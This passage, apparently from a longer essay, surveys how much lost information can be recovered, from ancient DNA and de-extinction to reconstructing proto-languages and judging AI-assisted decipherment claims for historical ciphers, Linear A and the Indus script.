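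Ramos-Madrigal and colleagues estimate that DNA decays about 4 times as fast in the Caribbean as in temperate North America, and 14 times as fast as in Greenland and Alaska. In their slowest-decaying sample, more than 99.9% of fragments would be shorter than 30 bases after about 5,300 years. They conclude that recovering DNA from Caribbean skeletons older than about 5,000 years will be extremely difficult. The formula above gives a *k* of about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ for that sample, eight times the moa figure, but at least a factor of two arises because the Caribbean figure is based mainly on nuclear DNA and the moa figure on mitochondrial DNA.

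That limit does not apply to every hot country. *Scientists show that DNA can last for up to 50,000 years* (Killgrove, 2026) reports DNA from South African animals of the last ice age. At the Caribbean rate, a 30-base stretch would have less than a 10⁻²⁸ chance of surviving 50,000 years, so the DNA in those bones must have decayed far more slowly.

### The oldest DNA

The oldest DNA from individual animals comes from mammoths that died in Siberia more than a million years ago. The exact age of the oldest is uncertain. *A Million Years of Mammoth Mitogenome Evolution* (Chacón-Duque, Thomas Thorpe and colleagues, 2025) gives ages of 1.1 to 1.6 million years for the two oldest mammoths with genome-wide data, while Kazanskii and colleagues put the record at about 1.3 million.

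Radiocarbon dating only works back to about 50,000 years ago. Researchers date older bones from the surrounding layers of sediment or with a molecular clock, which estimates a specimen's age from the mutations its DNA lacks compared with later animals. Chacón-Duque and colleagues found that dating several undated mammoths together made them all seem too old. When they dated each one separately, the results agreed better with the sediments.

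A record for the oldest DNA can also mislead readers about how much of a genome survived. Scientific American reports that researchers recovered 70 to 80% of the genome from the youngest of three very old mammoths, and 25 to 30% from the second oldest. From the oldest they recovered about 60 million base pairs, equal to only 2% of a human-sized genome, but that was enough to work out how the animal was related to later mammoths.

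The oldest DNA recovered from sediment is about 2 million years old. Kjær, Pedersen and colleagues (2022), in *A 2-million-year-old ecosystem in Greenland uncovered by environmental DNA*, identified 102 genera of plants in frozen ground in the far north of Greenland, along with animals including mastodons, reindeer and geese. They explain the DNA's survival partly by "thermal age", the time that would cause the same damage at a constant 10 °C. At the site's average temperature of −17 °C, 2 million years do only as much damage as 2,700 years at 10 °C. At the moa decay rate, that would leave fragments averaging 67 bases, and their own calculation suggested an average of 50 was plausible.

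Clay probably helped as well, because DNA that sticks to a mineral surface is harder for enzymes to break down. In laboratory tests, the clay mineral smectite held 200 times as much DNA as quartz. Smectite also bound the DNA more tightly, and the extraction method recovered only about 5% of it, compared with 40% from quartz. Much of the DNA in such sediments may therefore still be there but go unrecovered.

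Other finds come from places where few people would have looked for DNA:

- ScienceAlert's *Scientists Dug Through Ancient Squirrel Poop And Found a Huge Surprise* (2026) describes frozen droppings in Canada's Yukon that preserved DNA for up to 700,000 years, some of it from woolly mammoths.
- Cassella (2026), in *Scientists Recovered 22,000-Year-Old Human DNA From Cave Dirt*, reports DNA from several people in a layer of a Spanish cave that contains no human remains.
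- *Eemian palaeogenetics demonstrates loss of diversity in modern fallow deer (Dama dama)* reports well-preserved DNA about 120,000 years old from outside the permafrost, though it expects few other sites of that age to match it.

DNA from sediment usually shows which species were present rather than giving one animal's genome, because fragments from many individuals and species are mixed together and nothing marks which ones came from the same body.

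### Proteins older than any DNA

Some proteins last much longer. In *Phylogenetically informative proteins from an Early Miocene rhinocerotid*, Paterson, Mackie and colleagues (2025) extracted proteins from the tooth enamel of a rhinoceros that lived 21 to 24 million years ago in what is now the Canadian Arctic. Tightly packed enamel acts as a closed container, and the cold also helped preserve the proteins. The researchers estimate a thermal age of 2.5 million years at 10 °C, with an uncertainty of 2.5 million years.

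Researchers recovered parts of seven proteins, covering at least 251 amino acids. There are 20 standard amino acids, so each one carries at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, and 251 of them carry at most about 1,100 bits. A genome the size of ours takes over 5 million times as many bits to record.

The tooth added even less than 1,100 bits of new information, because every variant in it was already known from other mammals. But the combination of variants showed where the animal belonged on the family tree. The analysis suggests that its lineage split from all the other rhinoceroses in the comparison between about 41 and 25 million years ago. Enamel proteins can therefore reveal some of an animal's ancestry even when almost all of its genome is gone.

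### The Christmas Island rat

The Christmas Island rat is a much more favorable case because it became extinct little more than a century ago, museums have specimens, and close relatives are still alive. In *Mapping the Genomic Limits of De-Extinction*, Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) used it to test how completely an extinct genome can be reconstructed. They combined DNA from two specimens and mapped it to the genomes of the black rat and the brown rat.

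The black rat was the better match. An average of 68 fragments covered each position in its genome, yet 3.44% of positions had none. Chance cannot explain these gaps, because if fragments landed at random, the probability of missing a given position would be e⁻⁶⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, and the genome would have no gaps.

To find the cause, Lin and colleagues simulated DNA fragments from a brown rat genome they knew in full. The fragments covered the whole genome, so any gaps had to come from the method.

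| Source of the fragments | Reference genome | Share of the reference covered |
|---|---|---|
| Brown rat, simulated | The same brown rat genome | just over 99% |
| Brown rat, simulated | Black rat | about 96% |
| Christmas Island rat, real | Black rat | 96.56% |
| Christmas Island rat, real | Brown rat | 95.35% |

The simulated brown rat DNA, with or without ancient damage, left about as much of the black rat genome uncovered as the real DNA from the extinct rat did. Sequencing to a depth of 110 did not help. The 3.44% therefore mainly reflects the limits of mapping to another species and is poor evidence that the missing DNA has been destroyed.

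The Christmas Island rat may never have had some of the sequences at the uncovered positions. Others may have changed so much that the software could not match them. If so, the fragments are still in the data, and a better method might place them. The figure counts only positions in the black rat's genome, so it also leaves out any sequence that the extinct rat had and the black rat lacks.

Repeated sequences are harder to reconstruct. Suppose an identical stretch of 1,000 bases, R, appears twice in a genome, once between A and B and once between C and D. If every copy of the DNA has broken into fragments of 100 bases or fewer, sequencing more of them can't show whether the order was A–R–B and C–R–D or A–R–D and C–R–B, because both would produce the same fragments. A relative's genome can suggest which order is more likely, but the extinct animal may have differed from its relative.

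Deeper sequencing helps correct errors in the parts of the genome that are covered. When Lin and colleagues increased the depth of a simulated damaged sample from 100 to 110, about 496,000 apparent differences from the black rat appeared and 301,000 vanished. Most of those that vanished were in places with few or poor-quality fragments.

### What living relatives can supply

Mapping DNA fragments to a living relative's genome gets harder as the nearest relative becomes more distant. *Using in silico predicted ancestral genomes* (Vieira, Samaniego Castruita and Gilbert, 2020) found that only about 5% of fragments from a tinamou, a South American bird, could be mapped to the genome of an ostrich, whose lineage split from the tinamou's about 80 million years ago. The moa's lineage split from both of theirs an estimated 50 to 80 million years ago, so a nearly complete moa genome would be extremely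 hard to produce this way. Assembling one without a reference genome usually requires much longer fragments than old bones contain.

Vieira and colleagues tried to create a closer reference by inferring the genomes of extinct ancestors. They aligned the genomes of living songbirds, used the birds' family tree to calculate how likely each DNA letter was at each position in an ancestor's genome, and chose the most likely one. To test the result, they left one species out, simulated fragments from its genome and tried to map them.

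For a bird whose closest relative in the study diverged 40 million years ago, 71% of fragments mapped to that relative's genome. Replacing parts of that genome with an ancestor's sequence, where it could be inferred, raised the share to 81.5%. For the common starling, whose closest relative diverged 20 million years ago, about 95% of fragments already mapped, and using the inferred ancestor brought no improvement.

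An inferred ancestor makes a better reference than a living relative because it lacks the changes the relative has accumulated since the split. But it also lacks the changes on the extinct species' own branch, which no living relative inherited. Lin and colleagues counted about 59 million single-letter differences between the Christmas Island rat and the black rat. If half arose on each branch, about 30 million belong to the extinct rat alone. Without remains, even a perfect reconstruction of the common ancestor would be wrong at all of those positions.

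Researchers can learn a great deal about an ancestor from its relatives. Vieira and colleagues cite work inferring more than 500 million bases of the genome of the common ancestor of birds and crocodiles. No bone of that ancestor could still contain DNA to check the result against, so researchers can test the method only on cases where they know the answer.

### Hans Jonatan's descendants

Descendants can preserve parts of a particular person's genome. Hans Jonatan was born in the Caribbean in 1784 to an enslaved African mother and a European father. He moved to Iceland in 1802, married and had two children. Geneticists tested 182 of his 788 descendants, sequenced the whole genomes of 20 of them and reconstructed 38% of the genome he had inherited from his mother. They inferred from it that she came from the region of present-day Benin, Nigeria and Cameroon.

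The most they could have expected was 75%. Hans Jonatan had two copies of each stretch of DNA, one from each parent, and passed one of them at random to each child. The chance that a given child did not receive his mother's copy was 1/2, and the chance that neither child did was 1/4. With *n* children, the expected share that reaches at least one of them is

1 − (1/2)ⁿ

This comes to 94% for four children and 99% for seven. These are averages, and because people inherit DNA in long blocks, the share in a particular family can differ considerably.

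The geneticists therefore recovered about half of what his children were expected to have inherited. Some of the rest was lost in later generations, and three quarters of the descendants had not been tested. Testing all 788 might recover more, but no number of descendants could supply DNA that his two children never received. The quarter that the children were expected not to inherit could only come from his own remains or from other relatives of his mother.

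Finke, Kourakos and colleagues (2021), in *Ancestral haplotype reconstruction in endogamous populations using identity-by-descent*, point out that this case was unusually simple because the African segments were easy to recognize in his descendants and all came from him. They studied a harder case, an Amish community in Pennsylvania whose members often married distant cousins, so the same ancestor could appear several times in one person's family tree.

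One study used a family tree of 1,338 people over 12 generations, and genetic data for 394 of the most recent, to infer the DNA of their ancestors. Its program finds long stretches of DNA that two or more people share and lists the ancestors who could have passed them on. It chooses the most likely source for each stretch, checks whether the pieces assigned to each ancestor fit together into two copies of the chromosome, and tries another source for any pieces that conflict.

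For each chromosome, the program reconstructed an average of 224 ancestors and recovered 79% of their DNA as these shared stretches. This is much higher than Hans Jonatan's 38%, but it excludes the ancestors for whom the method failed. Of the 944 people without genetic data, 686 had tested descendants, and the program succeeded for about a third of those 686. The other 258 had no tested descendants, and Finke and colleagues did not expect to recover any of their DNA.

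Some ambiguities remain however good the data are. If a couple had children only with each other, a stretch of DNA shared by their descendants could have come from either spouse, and usually the program can only assign it to the couple. If one spouse also had children with someone else, any stretch that also appears in those children's descendants probably came from that spouse.

### The dire wolf and what a genome leaves out

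In April 2025 Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. The company's scientists had sequenced DNA from a tooth and a skull. They made 20 edits to the DNA of gray wolf cells and cloned the cells, and surrogate dogs gave birth to three pups. Colossal described dire wolf and gray wolf DNA as 99.5% identical. In a genome of about 2.4 billion bases, the remaining 0.5% amounts to about 12 million differences.

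Specialists on wild dogs at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor acceptable stand-ins for them. Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, had argued that an animal that looks like a dire wolf can reasonably be called one, but she later described the pups as gray wolves with 20 edits.

Lin and colleagues write that nobody can realistically expect gene editing to reproduce an extinct animal's exact genome. They consider restoring a few traits consistent with the IUCN's definition of de-extinction. The dispute is partly about what would count as success. A handful of edits may be enough to reproduce a few traits that the ancient DNA supports, but they do not recover the dire wolf's genome, because nearly all of the pups' DNA is from the gray wolf.

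Even a perfect copy of one dire wolf's genome would leave out most of the variation within the species. A variant carried by 1% of the chromosomes in a population has an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of ten animals. Researchers would need about 150 animals for a 95% chance of finding it, and few extinct species have left that many well-preserved skeletons.

A genome also doesn't directly show which genes were active in which tissues. RNA holds some of this information, but it usually breaks down faster than DNA. *Genetic analysis of 7,000 year old preserved goat leather* notes that preserved skin has revealed patterns of gene activity in the Tasmanian tiger and the woolly mammoth. These patterns reflect only the tissue and moment preserved, and cannot show gene activity in an embryo.

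An animal's gut microbes had their own genomes. Teeth sometimes preserve DNA from germs that infected the animal, and frozen droppings may contain some of its gut microbes, but most of the microbes in a buried skeleton arrived after the animal died.

Learned behavior leaves even less evidence. The chemistry of dire wolf bones can show what kinds of prey the animals ate, and healed injuries may suggest that the prey fought back. But only living dire wolves could pass on how a pack hunted and what else the young learned from older animals, and the three pups have none to learn from.

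## Reconstructing lost languages and reading unknown scripts

Language is learned behavior too, but it leaves far more evidence than a wolf pack's way of hunting. A dead language may have living descendants, and its speakers may have written some of it down. Linguists can work back from the descendants to words that nobody recorded. Inscriptions are more direct evidence, but they may be unreadable if nobody knows the script or the language.

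### The comparative method

A proto-language is the unrecorded common ancestor of a language family. Linguists infer it from its descendants, and for more than a century their main tool has been the comparative method. *Unsupervised Protoform Reconstruction through Parsimonious Rule-guided Heuristics and Evolutionary Search* (Kpoglu, 2025) describes this method as a series of steps leading from word lists in related languages to the ancestral forms. The steps are easiest to follow when we know the answer, so suppose that no Latin text had survived and we wanted the Latin word for "hundred".

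| Meaning | Italian | Spanish | French | Sardinian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hundred | cento | ciento | cent | kentu |
| sky | cielo | cielo | ciel | kelu |
| wax | cera | cera | cire | kera |
| body | corpo | cuerpo | corps | corpus |

1. Collect cognates, which are words in different languages that come from the same ancestral word. The four words for "hundred" qualify. Romanian is no help, because its speakers replaced the inherited word with *sută*, probably a loan from Slavic.
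2. Find regular sound correspondences. "Hundred" begins with a *ch* sound in Italian, *th* in the Spanish of Spain, *s* in French and *k* in Sardinian. "Sky" and "wax" show the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be an accident.
3. Posit an ancestral sound for each correspondence. *K* often turns into *ch* or *s* before *e* and *i* in the world's languages, and the opposite change is rare. "Body" begins with *k* in all four languages, but a different vowel follows. A single ancestral *k* that softened before *e* and *i* everywhere except in Sardinian explains all four rows. Sardinian also keeps a final *-u* distinct from *-o*, which Italian and Spanish have merged, so the ancestral word probably ended in *-u*.
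4. Work out the order of the changes. Italian *chi* ("who") comes from a word that began with *kw*, and its first sound is now *k*, even though an *i* follows. The softening must therefore have ended before *kw* became *k*, or Italians would say "chee".

The result is *kentu*. The Romans wrote *centum* and pronounced the *c* as *k*, so the method gets five sounds right and misses the final *m*. Without Sardinian, a linguist working from the other three languages might well have posited *ch* or *ts* at the beginning.

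The same reasoning applies to languages that were never written down. English has *f* in *father* and *foot* where Greek and Sanskrit have *p*. Linguists infer from many such matches that there was a *p* in Proto-Indo-European, the ancestor of most European and many South Asian languages.

Real data are less regular than this example. Frederic Blum and Johann-Mattis List report in the *Proceedings for the 6th International Workshop on Computational Approaches to Language Change* (2026) that irregular correspondences are more common than the classic theory of sound change predicts. They also devised a measure of regularity. In tests based on real data, they replaced one word in a set of cognates with an irregular one, and their program identified the replacement 85% of the time.

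### What the descendants no longer show

No modern descendant of *centum* has kept the final *m*, so a linguist comparing them would have no reason to suspect it had existed. Mergers cause a similar loss. In Latin, *malum* meant "evil" if the *a* was short and "apple" if it was long, and every Romance language has merged the two vowels. *Ab Antiquo* (2019), which trained neural networks to reconstruct Latin, found vowel length so hard to recover that it also tested versions of the data without vowel length. If long and short *a* had been equally common and nothing else distinguished them, each merged vowel would lose one bit of information. Comparing more descendants would not recover it, because they would all have inherited the same merger.

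Sometimes a contrast moves from one part of a word to another. In many Tibetan languages, differences between consonants have become differences in pitch. Research in the same workshop proceedings tested this by flattening the pitch of recordings and giving them to speech-recognition software. The software performed best on the Amdo dialects, which have no tones, and worst on the fully tonal Ü-Tsang varieties, with the Kham dialects in between. A linguist who compared only consonants would wrongly conclude that the tonal varieties had lost the old contrast.

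Replaced words are harder to recover. The Latin for "fire" was *ignis*, but Italian *fuoco*, Spanish *fuego* and French *feu* all come from *focus*, which meant "hearth". Someone comparing these languages would reconstruct *focus* correctly but give it the wrong meaning, and would never learn of *ignis*.

Words can also look older than they are. *Neural Recovery of Historical Lexical Structure in Bantu Languages from Modern Data* (2026) trained a neural network only on modern Bantu languages and found 728 sets of nouns and 1,525 sets of verbs that might be cognates. Most of these fit what linguists have reconstructed for Proto-Bantu, spoken about 4,000 to 4,500 years ago. But the results cannot definitively show which words were inherited from Proto-Bantu and which were later regional innovations.

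For similar reasons, a reconstructed language may never have existed in exactly the form linguists give it. The LessWrong post *on the role of proto languages* compares reconstructed languages to constellations, whose stars look equally distant but are not. The reconstructed words of Proto-Indo-European may likewise come from different periods, so that no single generation used them all.

Most of how people used a language also disappears. Descendant languages may preserve a verb and its endings, but linguists can rarely tell from them which phrases were rude, what made a joke funny or how a speaker addressed a stranger. If linguists recovered the sound and full meaning of 2,000 words, that would be 620,000 bits at Mollica and Piantadosi's 310 bits per word. This is about 5% of their estimate for one adult's knowledge of a language.

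If a language had no relatives and nobody wrote it down, linguists have nothing to compare. A few of its words may survive in neighboring languages as loanwords or place names, but linguists often cannot tell which ones, let alone what they originally meant.

### Reconstruction by computer

*Improved Reconstruction of Protolanguage Word Forms* (Bouchard-Côté, Griffiths and Klein, 2009) describes a program that applies the comparative method by calculating probabilities. The program takes sets of cognates and a family tree from linguists. It assumes that each sound in a word may stay the same, change, disappear or have another sound added beside it as the word passes down each branch. It estimates how likely each change is, favoring common changes and sound sequences typical of each language, and then searches for ancestral words that make the modern ones probable.

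For example, "to cry" is *taŋis* in Taiof, *aŋi* in Lau and *angi* in Kwara'ae, three languages of the southwest Pacific. (The letter ŋ stands for the *ng* in "sing".) Linguists reconstruct the ancestral form as *taŋis*, so Lau and Kwara'ae have lost the first and last consonants. The program reconstructed Proto-Oceanic from 64 modern languages, and its accuracy improved with more languages.

In *Automated reconstruction of ancient languages using probabilistic models of sound change* (2013), Bouchard-Côté, Hall and colleagues extended the approach to 637 languages in the Austronesian family, which stretches from Madagascar to Easter Island. More than 85% of the program's reconstructed words were within one character of a linguist's reconstructions.

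That figure measures agreement with an expert rather than accuracy about the past. Nobody recorded Proto-Austronesian, and the linguist and the program worked from the same descendants. If a consonant disappeared from all of those languages, both would leave it out, and the program's answer would still count as correct. An allowance of one character is also generous for short words, since *kentu* would count as a success for Latin *centum*, pronounced *kentum*.

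Latin allows a stricter test because the original words survive. *Ab Antiquo* used 8,799 sets of Romance cognates. Its networks trained on 7,038 of these sets, along with the Latin words they came from, and then predicted the Latin words for sets they had not seen. *Transformed Protoform Reconstruction* (2023) used the same Romance data with a Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. On Latin spelling, it was only 1.41 percentage points more accurate than the older kind of network. The gain was 4.03 points for Middle Chinese, where the data covered 39 modern varieties but only 804 sets of cognates.

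These networks trained on thousands of Latin words, but an unrecorded language has no known words to train on. Kpoglu's method is closer to the real task because it does not train on the Latin words. It starts with the forms that require the fewest changes, applies sound rules in reverse to produce alternatives, and repeatedly alters the candidates and discards the worst. On 5,419 sets of cognates from five languages, it got 50.6% of characters right. A rebuilt version of a 2007 method by Bouchard-Côté and colleagues got 34.9%, and choosing the forms that require the fewest changes got about 47%.

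Even the 50.6% figure overstates how much the descendants reveal. Kpoglu removed vowel length from the data beforehand, so errors in it did not count against the program. People also wrote the sound rules by hand. For the Latin ending *-anum*, the simplest reconstruction is *-ano*, with no *m*, but one of the rules turns a final *o* back into *um*, which leads the program to *-anom*. That rule came from people who had read Latin, and nobody could write it for a real proto-language.

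However, the score may count some correct reconstructions as errors. The Romance languages come from everyday spoken Latin, which differed somewhat from the literary Latin in dictionaries. A program that recovered the spoken form exactly would lose marks wherever the two differ.

List describes another way to test reconstruction against fact in *Open Problems in Computational Historical Linguistics*. Someone who knew the usual sound correspondences could predict from German *Zoll* and Swedish *tull*, both meaning "customs", that English has a word *toll* with a similar meaning. List and a colleague made predictions like this for poorly studied languages and registered them publicly before fieldwork established the real words, so the answers could not influence the predictions. The test applies to living languages, so it shows whether the correspondences are right but cannot reveal a sound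 that every descendant has lost.

### How far back the method reaches

Many historical linguists think the comparative method stops working for languages that separated more than about 8,000 to 10,000 years ago, because too few inherited words are left. In the 1950s the American linguist Morris Swadesh estimated that a language keeps about 86% of a list of 100 basic words over a thousand years. After two languages separate, both lose words, so after *t* thousand years they share about 0.86²ᵗ of the list.

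| Years since separation | Cognates left in a list of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 |
| 5,000 | 22 |
| 8,000 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 5 |
| 15,000 | 1 |

The real rate varies a lot, and Icelandic has changed much more slowly. But the table shows why the evidence runs out. If two unrelated words with the same meaning have a 5% chance of looking alike, a list of 100 will contain about five accidental matches, as many as the true cognates left after 10,000 years. The true cognates may also have changed so much that they no longer look alike. Five words of four sounds each would provide only 20 pairs of sounds, so most correspondences would occur only once and nobody could show that they were regular.

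Looser standards make chance matches more common. Suppose each comparison has a 2% chance of a false match, but a linguist looking for a relative of "hand" will also accept "arm", "finger", "give", "five" and five other meanings. The chance of at least one false match is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%.

Supporters of older families reply that averages are misleading because some words last much longer than others. In *Ultraconserved words point to deep language ancestry across Eurasia* (2013), Pagel, Atkinson and colleagues argued that people rarely replace the words they use most often. They reported 23 meanings, including "I", "thou", "who" and "mother", for which at least four of seven Eurasian language families seemed to share a cognate. They proposed that all seven came from one language spoken about 15,000 years ago.

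Critics pointed out that the paper took its ancestral words and cognate judgments from a database built largely by linguists who already favored such distant relationships. Pronouns are short, which makes accidental matches easy, and words for "mother" sound alike around the world partly because babies find *m* and *a* easy to say. The idea that some words are unusually stable is reasonable, but a word with a 50% chance of surviving 10,000 years has only a 12.5% chance of surviving 15,000 years in both of two lineages, and few words are even that stable.

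The Afroasiatic family, which includes Arabic, Hebrew, ancient Egyptian and Hausa, is a better argument against a fixed limit. Most linguists accept the family, and many think its common ancestor is more than 10,000 years old. Much of the evidence is shared grammar, such as matching sets of pronouns and verb prefixes, which is harder to explain by chance than a few similar words. Yet two large reconstructions of Afroasiatic vocabulary, both published in 1995, agree on very little. Linguists can therefore be confident that languages are related even when so much time has passed that most of the ancestral words can't be recovered.

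Disputes over proposed families such as Altaic and Nostratic have lasted for decades, partly because there is no accepted way to score a reconstruction. *Automating Comparative Reconstructions* (2023) proposes one. A program looks for the sound changes, borrowings and shifts of meaning that would turn an ancestral word list into a descendant's. It then estimates how often a randomly generated list could be derived from the same ancestor in as few steps. If random lists often can be, a linguist could have "reconstructed" a common ancestor for unrelated languages.

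The estimated chance of a random match was below 1 in 10,000 for all 237 comparisons between an accepted Austronesian proto-language and one of its descendants. This estimate correlated strongly with the age of the relationship. It also depended heavily on how many borrowings the reconstruction assumed, because each assumed borrowing can account for a word that doesn't fit.

The program also tested a disputed proposal that Austronesian is related to Ongan, a small family in the Andaman Islands that includes Jarawa and Onge. Of 74 Austronesian languages, 26 passed the test, a result described in the abstract as "promising, but not conclusive". The 74 tests were not independent, because these languages inherited many of the same words, so one accidental resemblance between Proto-Austronesian and Ongan could produce dozens of matches. If the tests had been independent, 26 passes at odds of 1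 in 10,000 would have been overwhelming evidence. The search also favors reconstructions that look unlikely to be random, which could make an accidental match seem more significant than it is.

### How much text a decipherer needs

When a language survives only in an unreadable script, the equivalent problem is that several readings may fit. Shannon worked out in 1949 how much text it takes to rule out all but one. The unicity distance is the length of text beyond which only one reading is likely to make sense:

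unicity distance = bits needed to specify the key / bits of redundancy per character

In a simple substitution cipher, every letter of the alphabet stands for another. The key can be any of 26! arrangements of the alphabet, about 4 × 10²⁶, so specifying one takes 88.4 bits. If all letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. In a short English text, where there is little context to help, each letter carries about 1.5 bits. The other 3.2 bits are redundancy, so the unicity distance is 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters.

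Redundancy exposes wrong keys. A wrong key usually produces gibberish, and each additional letter in the message makes it less likely that the result will look like English. For a 20-letter message, about 22 million keys would still give a passable reading, although many differ only in letters that the message doesn't use. With 40 letters, a false reading is very unlikely.

Larger codes need more text to solve. A code that replaces 500 syllables and words with 500 numbers in random order has a key of about 3,770 bits. If each number carries 3.2 bits of redundancy, the unicity distance is about 1,200 numbers. A single short dispatch might have many possible solutions, though other dispatches in the same code would help narrow them down. With a one-time pad, the key grows as fast as the message, so no amount of text is enough.

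Unicity distance is the amount of text a perfect decipherer would need, assuming the decipherer knows the language well enough to recognize a reading that makes sense. It doesn't measure how hard the search is.

### Unknown scripts in unknown languages

That assumption does not hold for Linear A, a script used on Crete from about 1800 to 1450 BC. The surviving inscriptions contain only about 7,500 characters, and nobody knows what language they are in.

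If someone knew the language, 7,500 characters might be plenty. A script of 90 signs, each standing for a syllable, has a key of about 459 bits. A sign that spells about two letters carries roughly 3 bits of information out of a possible 6.5, which leaves 3.5 bits of redundancy, so the unicity distance is only about 130 signs.

When the language is unknown, most of that redundancy is useless. A decipherer who reads *pa-ta-ri* cannot tell whether it is a word. The remaining clues are general, such as patterns common to many languages and the usual contents of Bronze Age accounts. If these provide 0.1 bits per sign, which is a guess, working out the sound values would take about 4,600 signs. Working out meanings would take many more, because choosing a rough English equivalent for each word from a list of 10,000 takes 13.3 bits. A dictionary of 1,000 words would therefore require about 133,000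 signs, nearly 18 times as many as survive.

Some inscriptions can be more informative than average. Many Linear A tablets are inventories, with signs for commodities followed by numbers. Scholars are fairly sure that *ku-ro* means "total", because the number after it often equals the sum of the numbers above. Arithmetic is the same in every language, so it can help identify a word even when the language is unknown.

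Linear B shows that an unknown script can be deciphered even when its language also seems unknown. The Mycenaeans adapted it from Linear A, and it survives in many more inscriptions than Linear A does. Alice Kober, a professor at Brooklyn College, noticed words that began the same way but ended differently, as if they had grammatical endings. The British architect Michael Ventris used patterns like these to work out which signs shared a consonant or a vowel. He then guessed that certain words were the names of Cretan towns. With the sound values this gave him, he could read other words as Greek, which he had not expected.

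A newly excavated tablet then provided an independent test of Ventris's sound values, which he had worked out without it. The tablet showed three-legged cauldrons and jars with different numbers of handles. Read with his values, the words beside the cauldrons included *ti-ri-po-de*, or "tripods", and those beside the jars correctly described how many handles each had.

### The ciphers that AI solved in 2026

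Before 2026, many historical ciphers were readable in principle, but nobody had put in the time. One was an 1809 letter to Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals, written in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer, gave it to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved it in six hours. The letter describes the positions of French and allied troops. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP report, Church needed to know very little about codebreaking or the period. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) adds that the model worked from one blurry scan of a reproduction in a 1969 French Army journal. It transcribed the marks and broke the code, tasks that different specialists usually do.

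Church then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the solution. Tomokiyo told AFP in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Some hard cases remained and might stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data for them.

We would expect this from unicity distance. Historians usually know the language of a diplomatic or military cipher, and roughly what a general's correspondent might write about. If the message is long enough, the right key is obvious once somebody tries it. The hard part is trying enough possibilities, and Church thought AI mostly contributed "persistence". But a faster search doesn't help when the message is too short to identify the right key, and it cannot produce a missing codebook.

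The solution to the "Cyphral Distich", a cipher from 1653, is less certain. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had solved it in 44 minutes, but a reader soon linked to a document disputing the solution. The cipher is only two lines of numbers, and a fluent reading of such a short text is weaker evidence that the solution is correct, especially if the solver was free to choose the type of cipher as well as the key.

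### The claims for Linear A and the Indus script

In June 2026, Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, claimed to have deciphered Linear A. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), a blog post by an acquaintance, explains his argument. Di Mino used Anthropic's Claude Code to write programs that search the inscriptions, and focused on a religious formula that recurs at five sanctuaries. Most of its signs also occur in Linear B, so scholars already had probable sounds for them. One verb contained sign 301, which is found only in Linear A. Di Mino read it as *na*, which made the verb *nawaya*, similar to the Semitic root N-W-Y, "to dwell". He concluded that Linear A records an extinct Semitic language related to Hebrew, then proposed readings for 40 signs and translations for 408 words.

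Scholars at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim in June but had apparently not released a verdict by early December. Cyrus Gordon had also argued in 1957 that the language was Semitic, but he did not persuade most specialists.

The match with N-W-Y is weaker evidence than it may seem. Hebrew has 22 consonants and therefore 10,648 possible three-consonant roots. If about 2,000 of them are real, a random combination would match a real root about 19% of the time, and someone free to try ten consonants for an unknown sign would have about an 88% chance of at least one match. The meaning of Di Mino's root suits a prayer at a shrine, which makes a coincidence less likely, but several roots might suit a prayer.

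The 408 translations are not independent support either. Specifying them takes about 5,400 bits, at 13.3 bits each, while the whole of Linear A provides only 750 bits at the guessed rate of 0.1 per sign. The rest would have to come from dictionaries of Semitic languages. That would be legitimate if the language is Semitic, but otherwise the translations are just plausible substitutes for the real meanings.

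Di Mino also proposes sounds for five previously unread Linear B signs, and this part of the claim is easier to test. Linear B writes Greek, so specialists can check whether the new sounds produce sensible Greek words in tablets he didn't use.

The Indus script is harder in some ways. People in what is now Pakistan and northwest India carved it on small stone seals between about 2500 and 2000 BC. On November 24, 2026, the data scientist Siva Raj announced that he and a collaborator had used Claude to read nearly two thirds of the inscriptions. According to National Geographic's *Can AI Crack the Code to the Indus Script?* (2026), Claude first told them that deciphering the script was impossible without a Rosetta Stone. Raj pointed out that Ventris hadn't had one and asked Claude to follow Ventris's method.

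They assumed that most signs stand for whole words and that many seals carry names and titles. Claude identified what each sign seemed to depict, such as a fish, and translated it into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda. It then compared the results with known names in each language, and Tamil fitted best. As a control, they scrambled the signs on the seals and ran the test again. They say they have deciphered 150 signs, which account for 86% of the legible signs in the inscriptions.

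Scrambling the signs is too weak a control to support the claim. It tests whether the signs' order matters, but order could matter in any language, or in a system of emblems that recorded no language. Some scholars do think the signs were closer to coats of arms. A better control is to try a language that cannot be right. Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, ran Japanese through Raj's code, found that the code could "read" the same seal, and concluded that the script "has not been cracked". The claim was still in dispute on December 4. Rajesh Rao, a computer scientist who applied AI to the script in 2009, advised against dismissing new methods out of hand but called for more rigor.

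Whether enough Indus writing survives to decipher the script depends mainly on how redundant the texts are. About 4,000 inscriptions survive, averaging about five signs each, for a total of about 20,000 signs. A key assigning each of 150 signs to one of 1,000 words contains about 1,500 bits of information. If the texts were in a known language that provided half a bit of redundancy per sign, 3,000 signs would be enough to determine the key. But lists of names and titles have little redundancy, because almost any combination of "fish", "star" and "lord" could be somebody's name. At 0.05 bits per sign, determining the key would require 30,000 signs, more than survive.

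Scholars could still accept a decipherment of the Indus script, as they did for Linear B, if it made sense of inscriptions that weren't used to produce it. Names would be a poor test because they can mean almost anything, so it would help to find longer texts or ones with pictures that match the words. Indus merchants also traded with Mesopotamia, where scribes wrote in cuneiform. A single object with the same message in both scripts could reveal more than any further analysis of the seals.

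## Restoring damaged texts and estimating what is missing

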